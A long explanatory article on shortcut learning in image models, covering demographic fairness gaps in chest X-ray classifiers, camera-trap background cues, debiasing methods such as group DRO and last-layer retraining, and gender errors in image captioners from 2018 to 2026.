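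The researchers measured how well a simple classifier could recover race, sex or age from each model's internal features. They also measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed a disease or declared an ill patient healthy. The gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Models whose features contained more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps. For example, the correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in identifying healthy patients.

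Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use demographic shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, because a training setting could increase both the demographic information and the gap without one causing the other.

Several methods almost closed the gaps on new patients from the same hospital, with little loss in overall performance. However, in models with smaller gaps, the reliability of the predicted probabilities often varied more between groups. The improvement also didn't transfer consistently to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

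*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a model trained at Stanford to identify healthy patients. At Stanford, it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, opening a gap that no test at Stanford could have revealed.

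Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, models whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the developer's own data. The training method that removes this information most directly also gave the best average result. One plausible reason is that the links between demographics and disease vary from place to place, so a model that doesn't use them is less affected when it is used somewhere new.

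Removing the information isn't always right, though. Sex is a risk factor for breast cancer, so removing it would discard medical evidence. It is harder to decide whether a model may use race as a proxy for something like poverty, and Yang and colleagues leave that decision to the people who deploy the model.

### Animals at new camera locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, its closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are only an illustration, and Beery and colleagues didn't replace the beach with grass to see whether the label changed.

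The main experiment by Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which stand in one place and take pictures automatically when something warm or moving passes. No photographer frames the pictures, and the background at each location stays almost constant. The dataset had 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covered 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

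| | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new locations, though the region and the animals were the same. Each location had its own mix of species, so a network could use the background as a shortcut and learn that a particular hillside usually means a coyote. The pneumonia network similarly learned that a Mount Sinai X-ray often means pneumonia.

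Cropping away most of the background reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably contributed to it. But the error rate still more than doubled at unfamiliar locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and a network may handle unfamiliar conditions badly even if it never used them to guess the species. The experiment measures the failure well but doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

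Researchers are still working on the problem of camera locations. *WildIng* (2026) tests its model on these pictures and on others from the African savanna, where the landscape differs even more.

### Other reasons for a drop

A model's accuracy can fall even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two groups of patients from one institution (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*). Its AUC was 0.76 for the first group and 0.67 for the second, which included patients from almost a year later in the pandemic. The patients or the disease may have changed in that time.

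New equipment is another common cause of failure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a 2026 review of kidney imaging, describes a model that did worse on scans from machines not made by General Electric. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, also from 2026, adds differences in contrast agents, patient demographics and disease prevalence to the causes. A model can fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner because they look different, even if it never used the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

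Labels can also differ. Zech and colleagues' software labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospital systems. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all outpatients.

Some cases are harder to detect than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. Nothing suggests that the network relied on a misleading cue.

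*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data, while sensitivity (the share of ill patients they detect) mostly stayed above 85%. A shortcut could produce this pattern, as the ink did, but so could a scanner that raises every score slightly while the cut-off for a positive result stays the same.

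To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the suspected cue or the model's access to it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. This model did better at an outside hospital than an ordinarily trained model, which suggests that relying on the beam's direction had caused part of the drop in performance.

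A model may seem to do worse for one group of patients only because that group has a different mix of diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore tests every group on the same mix. The models it studies, including versions adapted for medicine, have acceptable average scores that hide failures on particular diagnoses. These newer models thus have the same kind of hidden weakness as the network that missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains, though failure on one diagnosis isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut.

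### Which cases become known

We can't tell from these examples how common shortcuts are, because researchers chose many of them after noticing something suspicious, and a striking failure is easier to publish than a model that passed every check. Zech and colleagues, however, report all five of their natural comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals. The networks did significantly worse at the outside hospital in three, and the difference in the other two could have been chance.

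Failures can also go unreported because their causes are hard to spot. Auditors can find drains, ink and letters because these are easy to see and name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that medical audits usually sort patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex. These audits can't detect a failure caused by an image property that nobody recorded, such as a subtle difference in how a scanner processes its pictures.

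The most famous case may never have happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly on held-out pictures but failed on new ones, because all the original pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days. Other versions reverse the weather or replace it with the time of day.

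Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, told the story of the tank-detecting network in print in 1992 without naming a source. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions and found no original report. The most likely origin is a talk about such a network that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered hearing in Los Angeles around the early 1960s. Fredkin recalled suggesting afterwards that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is accurate, the story began as an objection from the audience that nobody is known to have tested.

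## Trials of remedies

A remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If a model makes fewer errors once researchers remove a cue, or remove the reward for using it, the cue probably caused some of those errors. But most remedies change several things at once. Equalizer did, and most of its gain came from a penalty that did not involve hiding the person. A remedy can also do harm that its main score doesn't measure.

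### Balancing the data

Equalising the numbers of women and men barely changed the errors in the 2018 study, perhaps because the links between gender and particular objects remained. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed those links too, as far as the labels allowed. One of their main models listed the objects in COCO photographs and another named the activity in imSitu photographs, so neither had to name a gender.

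Wang and colleagues measured leakage, meaning how well someone could guess a person's gender from an image's object labels. In COCO, for example, plates appear more often with women, so the label "plate" is a hint. The researchers trained a second network, the attacker, to guess gender from the labels alone. They tested it on equal numbers of women and men, so blind guessing would score 50%. The attacker scored 67.7% with COCO's true labels and 70.5% with the model's predictions.

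A fair comparison has to allow for the model's mistakes, because random mistakes would hide some of the hints. Wang and colleagues therefore changed true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. With these labels the attacker scored only 60.5%. They define bias amplification as the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta = \lambda_{\text{model}} - \lambda_{\text{data}} = 70.46 - 60.53 = 9.93 \text{ points}.$$

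The researchers then discarded pictures until every object appeared about equally often with women and with men. The true labels now revealed very little about gender (53.2%), but amplification was 10.4 points, about the same as before.

Wang and colleagues think the model used unlabelled cues, since COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object. For example, women and men might cook equally often in a dataset, while children, who have no label, often appear in cooking pictures and appear more often with women in general. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking would then label too many women as cooking. Wang and colleagues present this explanation as likely but untested.

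Balancing did reduce how much the model's predictions revealed about gender. The attacker's score on them fell from 70.5% to 63.2%. Amplification stayed the same because the true labels also revealed less. In imSitu the attacker's score fell less, from 76.9% to 74.8%.

The size of the amplification is also uncertain, because the attacker received the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. A model might give "handbag" a score of 0.3 for women without one and 0.1 for men without one. Both scores are too low for the model to output "handbag", but the attacker could still use them to distinguish the women from the men.

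Balancing was expensive as well. It left 6,156 of the 22,826 training pictures, and the model's F1 score fell from 53.8 to 42.9. (F1 combines the share of objects that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right.)

### Removing gender information

Instead of discarding pictures, researchers can train a network to discard whatever reveals gender. Wang and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which gives two networks opposite objectives. A critic tries to guess gender from the main network's internal features. The main network has to recognise objects while making the critic fail, so its loss is

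$$L_{\text{objects}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{critic}}.$$

The minus sign rewards the main network when the critic guesses badly, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that reward. The table gives results for COCO.

| Training | Amplification, points | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Balanced pictures | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| People blacked out | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Adversarial removal from the last features | 4.6 | 52.5 |
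| Balanced pictures and adversarial removal | 2.5 | 39.0 |

Wang and colleagues reported that adversarial training reduced amplification by 53% in COCO and 67% in imSitu, while lowering F1 by 1.2 and 2.2 points. Blacking people out lowered F1 more and reduced amplification less, perhaps because it also hides the objects they are holding. Forcing the predicted gender ratios back to those of the training data, as Zhao and colleagues had proposed, didn't help by this measure. In a model that predicted gender along with objects, amplification was 12.9 points before that correction and 13.2 after it. Adversarial training lowered it to 4.8. All these figures depend on how good the attacker is, and a better one might still detect gender from the predictions.

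One version of the method masks the regions of the picture itself that reveal gender. Meister and colleagues trained this version on COCO and found that only 23.2% of the pixels it removed were on people. The objects it most often affected included giraffes, trains and elephants. Meister and colleagues argue that such methods inevitably destroy information that a model needs to recognise objects.

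People fill only about 13% to 18% of a COCO picture on average, so a method that removed pixels at random would take about 85% of them from the scene. Compared with that baseline, 76.8% shows only a mild preference for removing people. The figure also covers only the picture-masking version, which was the weakest of the three that Wang and colleagues tried and left 8.0 points of amplification.

Removing part of the scene is not always a mistake, since a captioner should ignore the laptop when choosing between "man" and "woman". But it still needs those pixels to mention the laptop. Meister and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly take gender into account, such as training a separate classifier for each group.

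### Training on groups

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the information and changes what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a rare group hardly counts. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Suppose the group with the highest loss in Waterbirds is the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 training pictures, and training lowers that group's loss from 0.9 to 0.5. The average loss, which ordinary training minimizes, falls by less than 0.005, while the loss in the formula can fall by as much as 0.4. In practice the algorithm keeps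 a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so that the group's pictures have more influence on training.

Group DRO can fail when a network can fit every training picture, because every group's loss is then close to zero, leaving almost nothing to correct. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. On Waterbirds it was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every picture, and accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%. With the best settings it was 91.4%. A simpler network that saw pictures from each group equally often in training reached 88.0% with similar tuning, so most of the gain doesn't require group DRO.

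Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training picture. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a network's mistakes. They first train an ordinary network for a limited time. It learns the easy link between bird and background, so it misclassifies many of the pictures that break the link. They then train a second network on all the pictures, repeating the misclassified ones many times.

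On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Such pictures made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. The method apparently works by finding the right groups rather than particular pictures, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each misclassified picture for a random one from the same group.

Both methods retrain the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer, which weights the internal features to produce an answer. They fit the new layer to a small set of pictures in which all four groups are equally common.

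This can work only if the other layers already contain what is needed to recognise the bird, and there is good evidence that they do. One network, trained on birds shown only against matching backgrounds, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on birds against plain grey. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the useful features may have come from there. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

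They also returned to the pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, where Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied on the digit alone. A simple classifier could still recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not when it always matched. Theories that an easy cue prevents a network from learning a harder one therefore seem too strong for many realistic cases. Often the network learns both cues but gives the harder one too little weight.

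The table compares the three methods on Waterbirds. Each row gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and then for the remedy, both from the same paper.

| Method | Pictures with background labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation pictures | 63.7 → 91.4 | 97.0 → 93.5 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation pictures | 72.6 → 86.7 | 97.3 → 93.3 |
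| New last layer | Validation pictures | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |

Each remedy lowered average accuracy by about four points. This would be expected if the models stopped using the background, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the correct label.

Retraining only the last layer can't fix everything. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on the repainted ImageNet pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had made to discourage the use of texture. This raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on datasets that included medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the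 worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Just Train Twice needs no background labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% they got from ordinary training with well-chosen settings. Labels for 119 pictures were enough to avoid this drop, giving 86.9%.

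In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records. They tried the same number of settings for each method and trained more than 10,000 models. In their hardest test, with no labels for the cue at any stage, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 71.2% on Waterbirds, hardly better than the 69.1% of ordinary training. Group DRO, which could use only the two kinds of bird as its groups, got 73.1%. Training a new last layer still gave 89.0%, but its advantage over ordinary training across all 12 datasets was only about six points (66.2% against 59.9%).

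The rule for choosing among trained models mattered more than most of the methods. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal choice, the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced the gap to 1.8 points, and this rule needs only the ordinary labels. For Waterbirds, it would mean measuring accuracy separately for waterbirds and landbirds, without dividing the images by background.

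None of these methods improved results when the test contained kinds of background or other attributes that were missing from the training data. Models with better worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision in their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for that class were wrong. Similarly, a captioner could recognise more women but also call more men women, as happened when Hendricks and colleagues gave gender words ten times their usual weight.

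Applying group methods to a captioner would be harder still. A photograph can contain a laptop, a desk and a handbag, so it belongs to several groups, and group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues had this problem with online comments, which could mention several demographic groups. They merged the groups into four, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any demographic group. Merging all of COCO's objects that way would hide the difference between a laptop, which might suggest a man, and an umbrella, which might suggest a woman.

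### When one cue replaces another

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this effect, which is named after the game Whac-a-Mole.

Suppose a laptop and a desk always appear together, and a model gives each of them half the weight in favour of "man". If a new penalty applies only to the laptop, the model can avoid it by moving all the weight to the desk, without changing any prediction. In real pictures the two objects don't always appear together, so the desk would be a less exact substitute.

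The compression experiments by Stojnić and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't always occur. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that researchers have lacked a theory of when one shortcut replaces another.

Many trials of remedies would miss a model that replaced one shortcut with another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut and don't check whether it now uses meaningful features. The Waterbirds dataset has this weakness because its groups differ only in the kind of bird and the background. A model that stopped using the background and started using, say, the bird's position in the picture could still score well if position still predicted the kind of bird in the test set.

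Since the training data alone can't settle which cue will remain reliable, a remedy needs information from somewhere else.

### Language, edited pictures and robots

Gowda and colleagues took that information from language models. In one version of their method, a language model converts a description of each class into numbers, and training encourages the image network to treat two pictures as similar when the descriptions of their classes are similar. In the other, they insert a fixed piece of a language model between the image network and the final classifier. Neither version needs labels for the misleading cue.

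The second version worked better against shortcuts. On the CelebA pictures selected so that hair colour predicted gender, it raised accuracy for non-blonde women from 27.7% to 53.8%. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 20.2%. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary test with 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.1%. The first version raised ordinary accuracy but helped less with non-blonde women (47.7%) and waterbirds on land (18.2%). With either version, the network still got about four in five waterbirds on land wrong, so descriptions of birds may make a network somewhat more likely to use the bird but don't stop it from using the forest behind it.

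*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses edited pictures instead. Its target is a model that reports an object because the background suggests one. In the simplest version, the researchers split each picture into the object alone and the background alone. They then train the model to keep its answer for the object and to lower the probability of that answer for the background:

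$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The paper reports fewer invented objects in models such as LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, with overall performance the same or better in most tests.

However, blacking out an object leaves a hole the shape of the object, and a model could learn a new shortcut by answering "no" whenever it detects a hole. The researchers also tried filling the hole with invented scenery, which reduces this risk but may leave other traces of editing. A captioner would also need a different kind of edit, because the person is in the picture and only the word used for them is wrong.

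Shortcuts can also affect what a robot does. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In a simulation, they showed one group of tasks only from the left during training and another group only from the right, then swapped the views. The ordinary model never completed the task in the instruction. Instead, it often carried out a task it had seen from that camera view in training, scoring 0.73 on the paper's measure of such substitutions.

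An unfamiliar view could make any robot clumsy, but it wouldn't by itself make the robot perform the other task, so the model must have used the view as a proxy for the instruction.

To correct this, the researchers trained a separate network on videos with altered viewpoints, lighting and other features. It learned to represent the same movement similarly however the scene looked. They then trained the robot's model to predict that representation for the next few moments and to base its movements partly on the prediction. Success with swapped views rose from 0 to 0.58, and the substitution score fell to 0.05.

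In a broader test, the new model averaged a 69.1% success rate when the camera, lighting, background or image quality changed, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best competing model. But OpenVLA-OFT did much better under unaltered conditions (95.3% against 81.6%) and when only the background changed (93.6% against 70.0%). The method also requires its designers to decide which changes should make no difference, which is easy for camera angle but not for clothing when the task is to caption a picture of a person.

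### Leaving gender out

A captioner that writes "person" every time can't use the wrong gender word. Google took this approach in February 2020, when it told developers that its image-labeling service, Cloud Vision, would replace the labels "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person". Google explained that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance and that the gendered labels could reinforce unfair bias.

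The first reason is that even a caption that agrees with all five human describers may be wrong about the person in the photograph. *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making* (Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) criticises the 2018 captioning study for building a fixed distinction between "male" and "female" into its corrected model. Meister and colleagues doubt that predictions of gender have a clear meaning. A classifier might be predicting the gender of "the person most likely to be holding an umbrella" rather than that of the person in the photograph.

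Replacing gender words with neutral ones also removes correct information. In the 2018 test with the natural mix of pictures, doing this throughout the baseline's captions would have removed wrong words for 34.1% of the women and correct words for 46.3%. For men, the figures would have been 4.2% and 75.1%.

Losing gendered words matters most to blind people who depend on captions. Sighted people see at a glance how someone in a photograph presents themselves, but a blind reader can't learn that from "person". If a picture shows a woman handing a book to a man, the caption "a person hands a book to another person" also makes it harder to follow who is doing what. But a blind reader can't check "man" against the picture, so errors may harm them more too.

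Removing gender from a model's output doesn't necessarily change what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues compared models that predicted gender along with objects or activities to models that predicted only the objects or activities. Without the gender output, amplification fell from 12.9 to 9.9 points in COCO and from 21.9 to 20.5 in imSitu. The remaining amplification was in the object and activity labels. A service that never uses the word "woman" could still label women's activities as cooking too often.

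One compromise is to name gender only when the model is confident, say at a probability of 90% or more. In the earlier example of the person half turned away beside a laptop, "man" had a probability of 60%, so the caption would use "person". But confidence can also come from the scenery. In 90% of COCO's surfboard pictures, the only people shown are men, so a captioner that had learned this ratio could reach the threshold for "man" without any evidence from the surfer.

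## Gender errors in captions from 2021 to 2026

Recent models rarely confuse women with men in clear photographs of a single person. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available models on COCO, and the worst used a wrong gender word for 1.8% of the women, compared with 34.1% for the 2018 baseline. But when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" in pictures of two people at work, two of the six chose wrongly for more than 40% of one gender.

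These results depend on which pictures the researchers chose and what they counted as an error. Two earlier studies found that both choices can change the conclusions about a captioner.

### A test set with balanced objects

The balanced test set of 2018 had as many women as men but kept the links between gender and particular objects. Tang and colleagues built a test set that removed most of those links too. They took the test pictures from a widely used split of COCO and kept those that showed a single person. A program then picked 500 pictures of women and 500 of men so that each of COCO's 80 kinds of object appeared about equally often with both. Men's average share of the people pictured with an object fell from 65% to 52%.

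Existing captioners had a higher average rate of wrong gender words on the balanced test pictures (12.1%) than on the original ones (7.7%).

The broken links and the larger share of women in the new set both contributed to the rise, since the captioners made more errors on women (16.7% on average, compared with 7.7% for men). A rough estimate of each effect can be made by assuming that the original test pictures had three men for every woman, the ratio that Tang and colleagues give for COCO. If the seven captioners with ordinary training had made errors on men and women at the same rates as on the balanced set, they would have averaged about 9.4% on the original mix. By this estimate, the larger share of women accounts for more than half of the rise (from 9.4% to about 12%), and the broken links account for the rest (from just under 8% to 9.4%).

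The links mattered much more for some captioners than for others. AdapAtt uses attention, so it learns to weight different regions of the picture for each word. The same calculation gives it an error rate of about 9.6% on the original mix, but its actual rate was 5.5%, so it had probably been using the objects a good deal. TopDown receives separate information about each region that an object detector picks out. Both of its figures are 7.8%, so it apparently gained little from the links.

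On the balanced set, AdapAtt described 26.8% of the women as men but only 3.8% of the men as women. Its captions still scored higher than those of three of the other six captioners on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions. CIDEr compares whole sentences, so one wrong word lowers the score only slightly.

Training a captioner to raise its CIDEr score can make gender errors worse. Such training raised the score by 6.2% on average in the four captioners that Tang and colleagues tested. Errors on women also rose in three of them, including TopDown, where they went from 9.0% to 15.1%. In the fourth, errors on women fell and errors on men rose.

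Tang and colleagues also tried hiding the region that the captioner weighted most heavily for the gender word, then training the captioner to describe the rest of the picture with neutral words such as "person". If the captioner relied on the laptop, hiding it makes the new caption worse, so training pushes the captioner to use the person instead. This cut errors on women from 25.1% to 16.9% in the captioner they tested, and to 13.1% when they also supplied outlines of the people in a tenth of the pictures. Even with the outlines, the share of pictures in which attention peaked on the person rose only from 61.1% to 64.7%, so the position of the peak was a poor guide to the errors, as in 2018.

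### What the rest of the caption gives away

A captioner can write "woman" correctly and then add a handbag that she isn't carrying. Counting wrong gender words misses this, so Hirota and colleagues adapted the idea of leakage, which Wang and colleagues had used on object labels, to whole captions. Their metric is LIC, "leakage for image captioning":

1. Collect a model's captions for equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and replace every gender word with the same blank marker.
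2. Train a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words.
3. For each new caption, record the classifier's confidence if its guess is right and zero if it is wrong.
4. Average these scores, multiply by 100, and subtract the result of the same procedure on human captions.

In symbols,

$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D, \qquad \text{LIC}_M = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, r_i,$$

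where $s_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its guess for caption $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\text{LIC}_D$ is the score of the human captions. If the remaining words reveal nothing, the classifier is right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives a score of 25. If it is right about three captions out of four, with confidences of 90%, 70% and 60%, the score is 55. People use a richer vocabulary than captioners, so Hirota and colleagues first blank out any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

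The table gives results for five of the nine captioners they tested.

| Captioner | Wrong gender words, % | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| *Show and Tell* | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| The 2018 study's baseline | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Equalizer | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| TopDown | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 9.2 |

Equalizer made far fewer gender errors than its baseline, but the other words in its captions revealed more about gender. This result held with two other versions of the classifier, built on the language model BERT, which also gave Equalizer the higher score. The broader claim that every captioner amplifies bias is less secure, because *Show and Tell* scored −0.8 with one of the BERT classifiers, slightly below the human captions.

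Hirota and colleagues suspect that Equalizer, which is trained to get the gender word right, then adds words typical of that gender whether or not the picture supports them. Part of the increase in LIC could also come from how it is scored. Suppose a captioner always follows "man" with "in a suit" and "woman" with "in a dress". If it calls a third of the women men, it also describes that third as wearing suits, which makes it harder for the classifier to predict gender. Correcting the gender words would then raise LIC, even though the captioner still paired the same clothes with each gender word. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because OSCAR made fewer errors than Equalizer and still had a lower LIC.

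#### Is the language model to blame?

Hirota and colleagues hid parts of the pictures and recalculated $\text{LIC}_M$ to find out where the stereotyped words come from. They used OSCAR and SAT, an older captioner with attention.

| Hidden from the captioner | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The object most strongly linked to gender | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
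| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

The captions scored well above 25 even with the person and the object hidden. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the language model, the part of the captioner that puts words together, is a major source of the bias.

The experiment doesn't establish that. A language model with no visual clue to the person's gender would write the same kinds of captions for women and men, and the classifier could only guess. A score of 37 or 39 therefore means that the masked pictures still contained clues. This fits Meister and colleagues' finding that a classifier could often tell pictures of women from pictures of men with the person covered. The language model may well exaggerate a weak clue by turning it into a stock phrase.

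Hiding the most telling object made little difference, which suggests that no single object causes most of the bias. But the test excludes gender words, so it can't show whether a laptop changes "woman" to "man" in a caption.

On that question, Tang and colleagues blame the vision side, because the gender word is usually the second word of a caption, after "a" or "the", so no earlier word could have hinted at a gender. This rules out language bias triggered by earlier words, but not the general preference for "man" that Hendricks and colleagues described, which needs no such hint.

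### Six open models in 2026

The six models Xiang and colleagues tested are general vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures as well as caption them. The oldest, Qwen-VL, is from 2023, and the newest, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, are from 2025.

For captioning, the researchers used 1,065 COCO photographs of women and 1,065 of men, each showing one person. They kept a picture only if its human captions agreed on the gender and crowd workers had given the same label. The models described each picture in one sentence. A caption counted as wrong if it used words for the wrong gender or for both, and as correct if it used no gendered words.

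The other test used VisoGender, a set of photographs of people in 23 occupations. Some pictures show one person with an object, and others show two people, such as a doctor and a patient. The model receives a picture and an unfinished sentence, such as "The doctor and", and the researchers check whether the model gives "his" or "her" a higher probability as the next word. In the two-person pictures, the model must first identify which person is the doctor.

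The last two columns of the table give the error rate for women minus the error rate for men, in percentage points. A positive number means the model did worse on women.

| Model | Women mislabelled in captions, % | Men mislabelled in captions, % | Pronoun gap, one person | Pronoun gap, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1.03 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 27.5 | 45.4 |
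| Idefics3 | 1.78 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.09 | 0.00 | −13.0 | −35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.09 | 0.28 | −2.9 | −3.6 |

#### Why the caption errors are so low

The caption errors are rare. Idefics3 mislabelled 19 women and one man, while Qwen3-VL mislabelled one woman and three men.

Neutral words explain some of the low error rates. Phi-3.5-vision named a gender in only 21% of its captions, so it had few chances to be wrong. When Xiang and colleagues put eight captioned examples in the prompt, it named a gender in 91%, and its error rate on women rose from 0.1% to 1.6%. But Qwen3-VL named a gender for 83% of the women without any examples and made only one mistake. Even Idefics3 was wrong in only about 2% of the captions of women where it named a gender, compared with 42% for the 2018 baseline.

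The pictures were also easier than the full set used in 2018, because the researchers had removed most of the unclear cases. But this can't explain much of the improvement, since the 2018 baseline also did badly on clear pictures.

Some of the models had probably been trained on these photographs, together with captions that give the gender, because COCO has been public since 2014 and is a common source of training captions. Qwen-VL is the most likely case. Given two examples, its captions scored 47 on BLEU-4, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human ones, while the other five models scored between 11 and 36. Yet Qwen-VL made more errors on women than four of those five, so training on COCO doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error.

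Xiang and colleagues also tested captions on DCI, a newer collection with different photographs and caption writers. The numbers of errors on its 119 women and 119 men never differed by more than two. This suggests that the small gaps are not limited to COCO, although a gap could also be small because the captions made equal numbers of errors on both genders.

Unlike Tang and colleagues, they didn't balance the objects in the COCO pictures, so a model could still improve its accuracy by linking surfboards with men. But a model that always relied on such links would mislabel the women with surfboards, and the newest models make too few errors to be doing that often.

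#### Why the pronoun errors are higher

MiniCPM-o chose the wrong pronoun for 46.2% of the women in the two-person pictures and 0.8% of the men. Phi-3.5-vision made this error more often for men (42.1%) than for women (6.2%). In captions, each model's error rates for women and men had differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The pronoun test offers no neutral word. It also has the model complete a fragment of text, so the language patterns it has learned influence the answer more than they would if it were describing the picture. A model that confuses the doctor with the patient will often choose the wrong pronoun without relying on any stereotype about doctors. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that a model infers gender from occupation. MiniCPM-o's near-perfect record on men looks more like a general tendency to choose "his".

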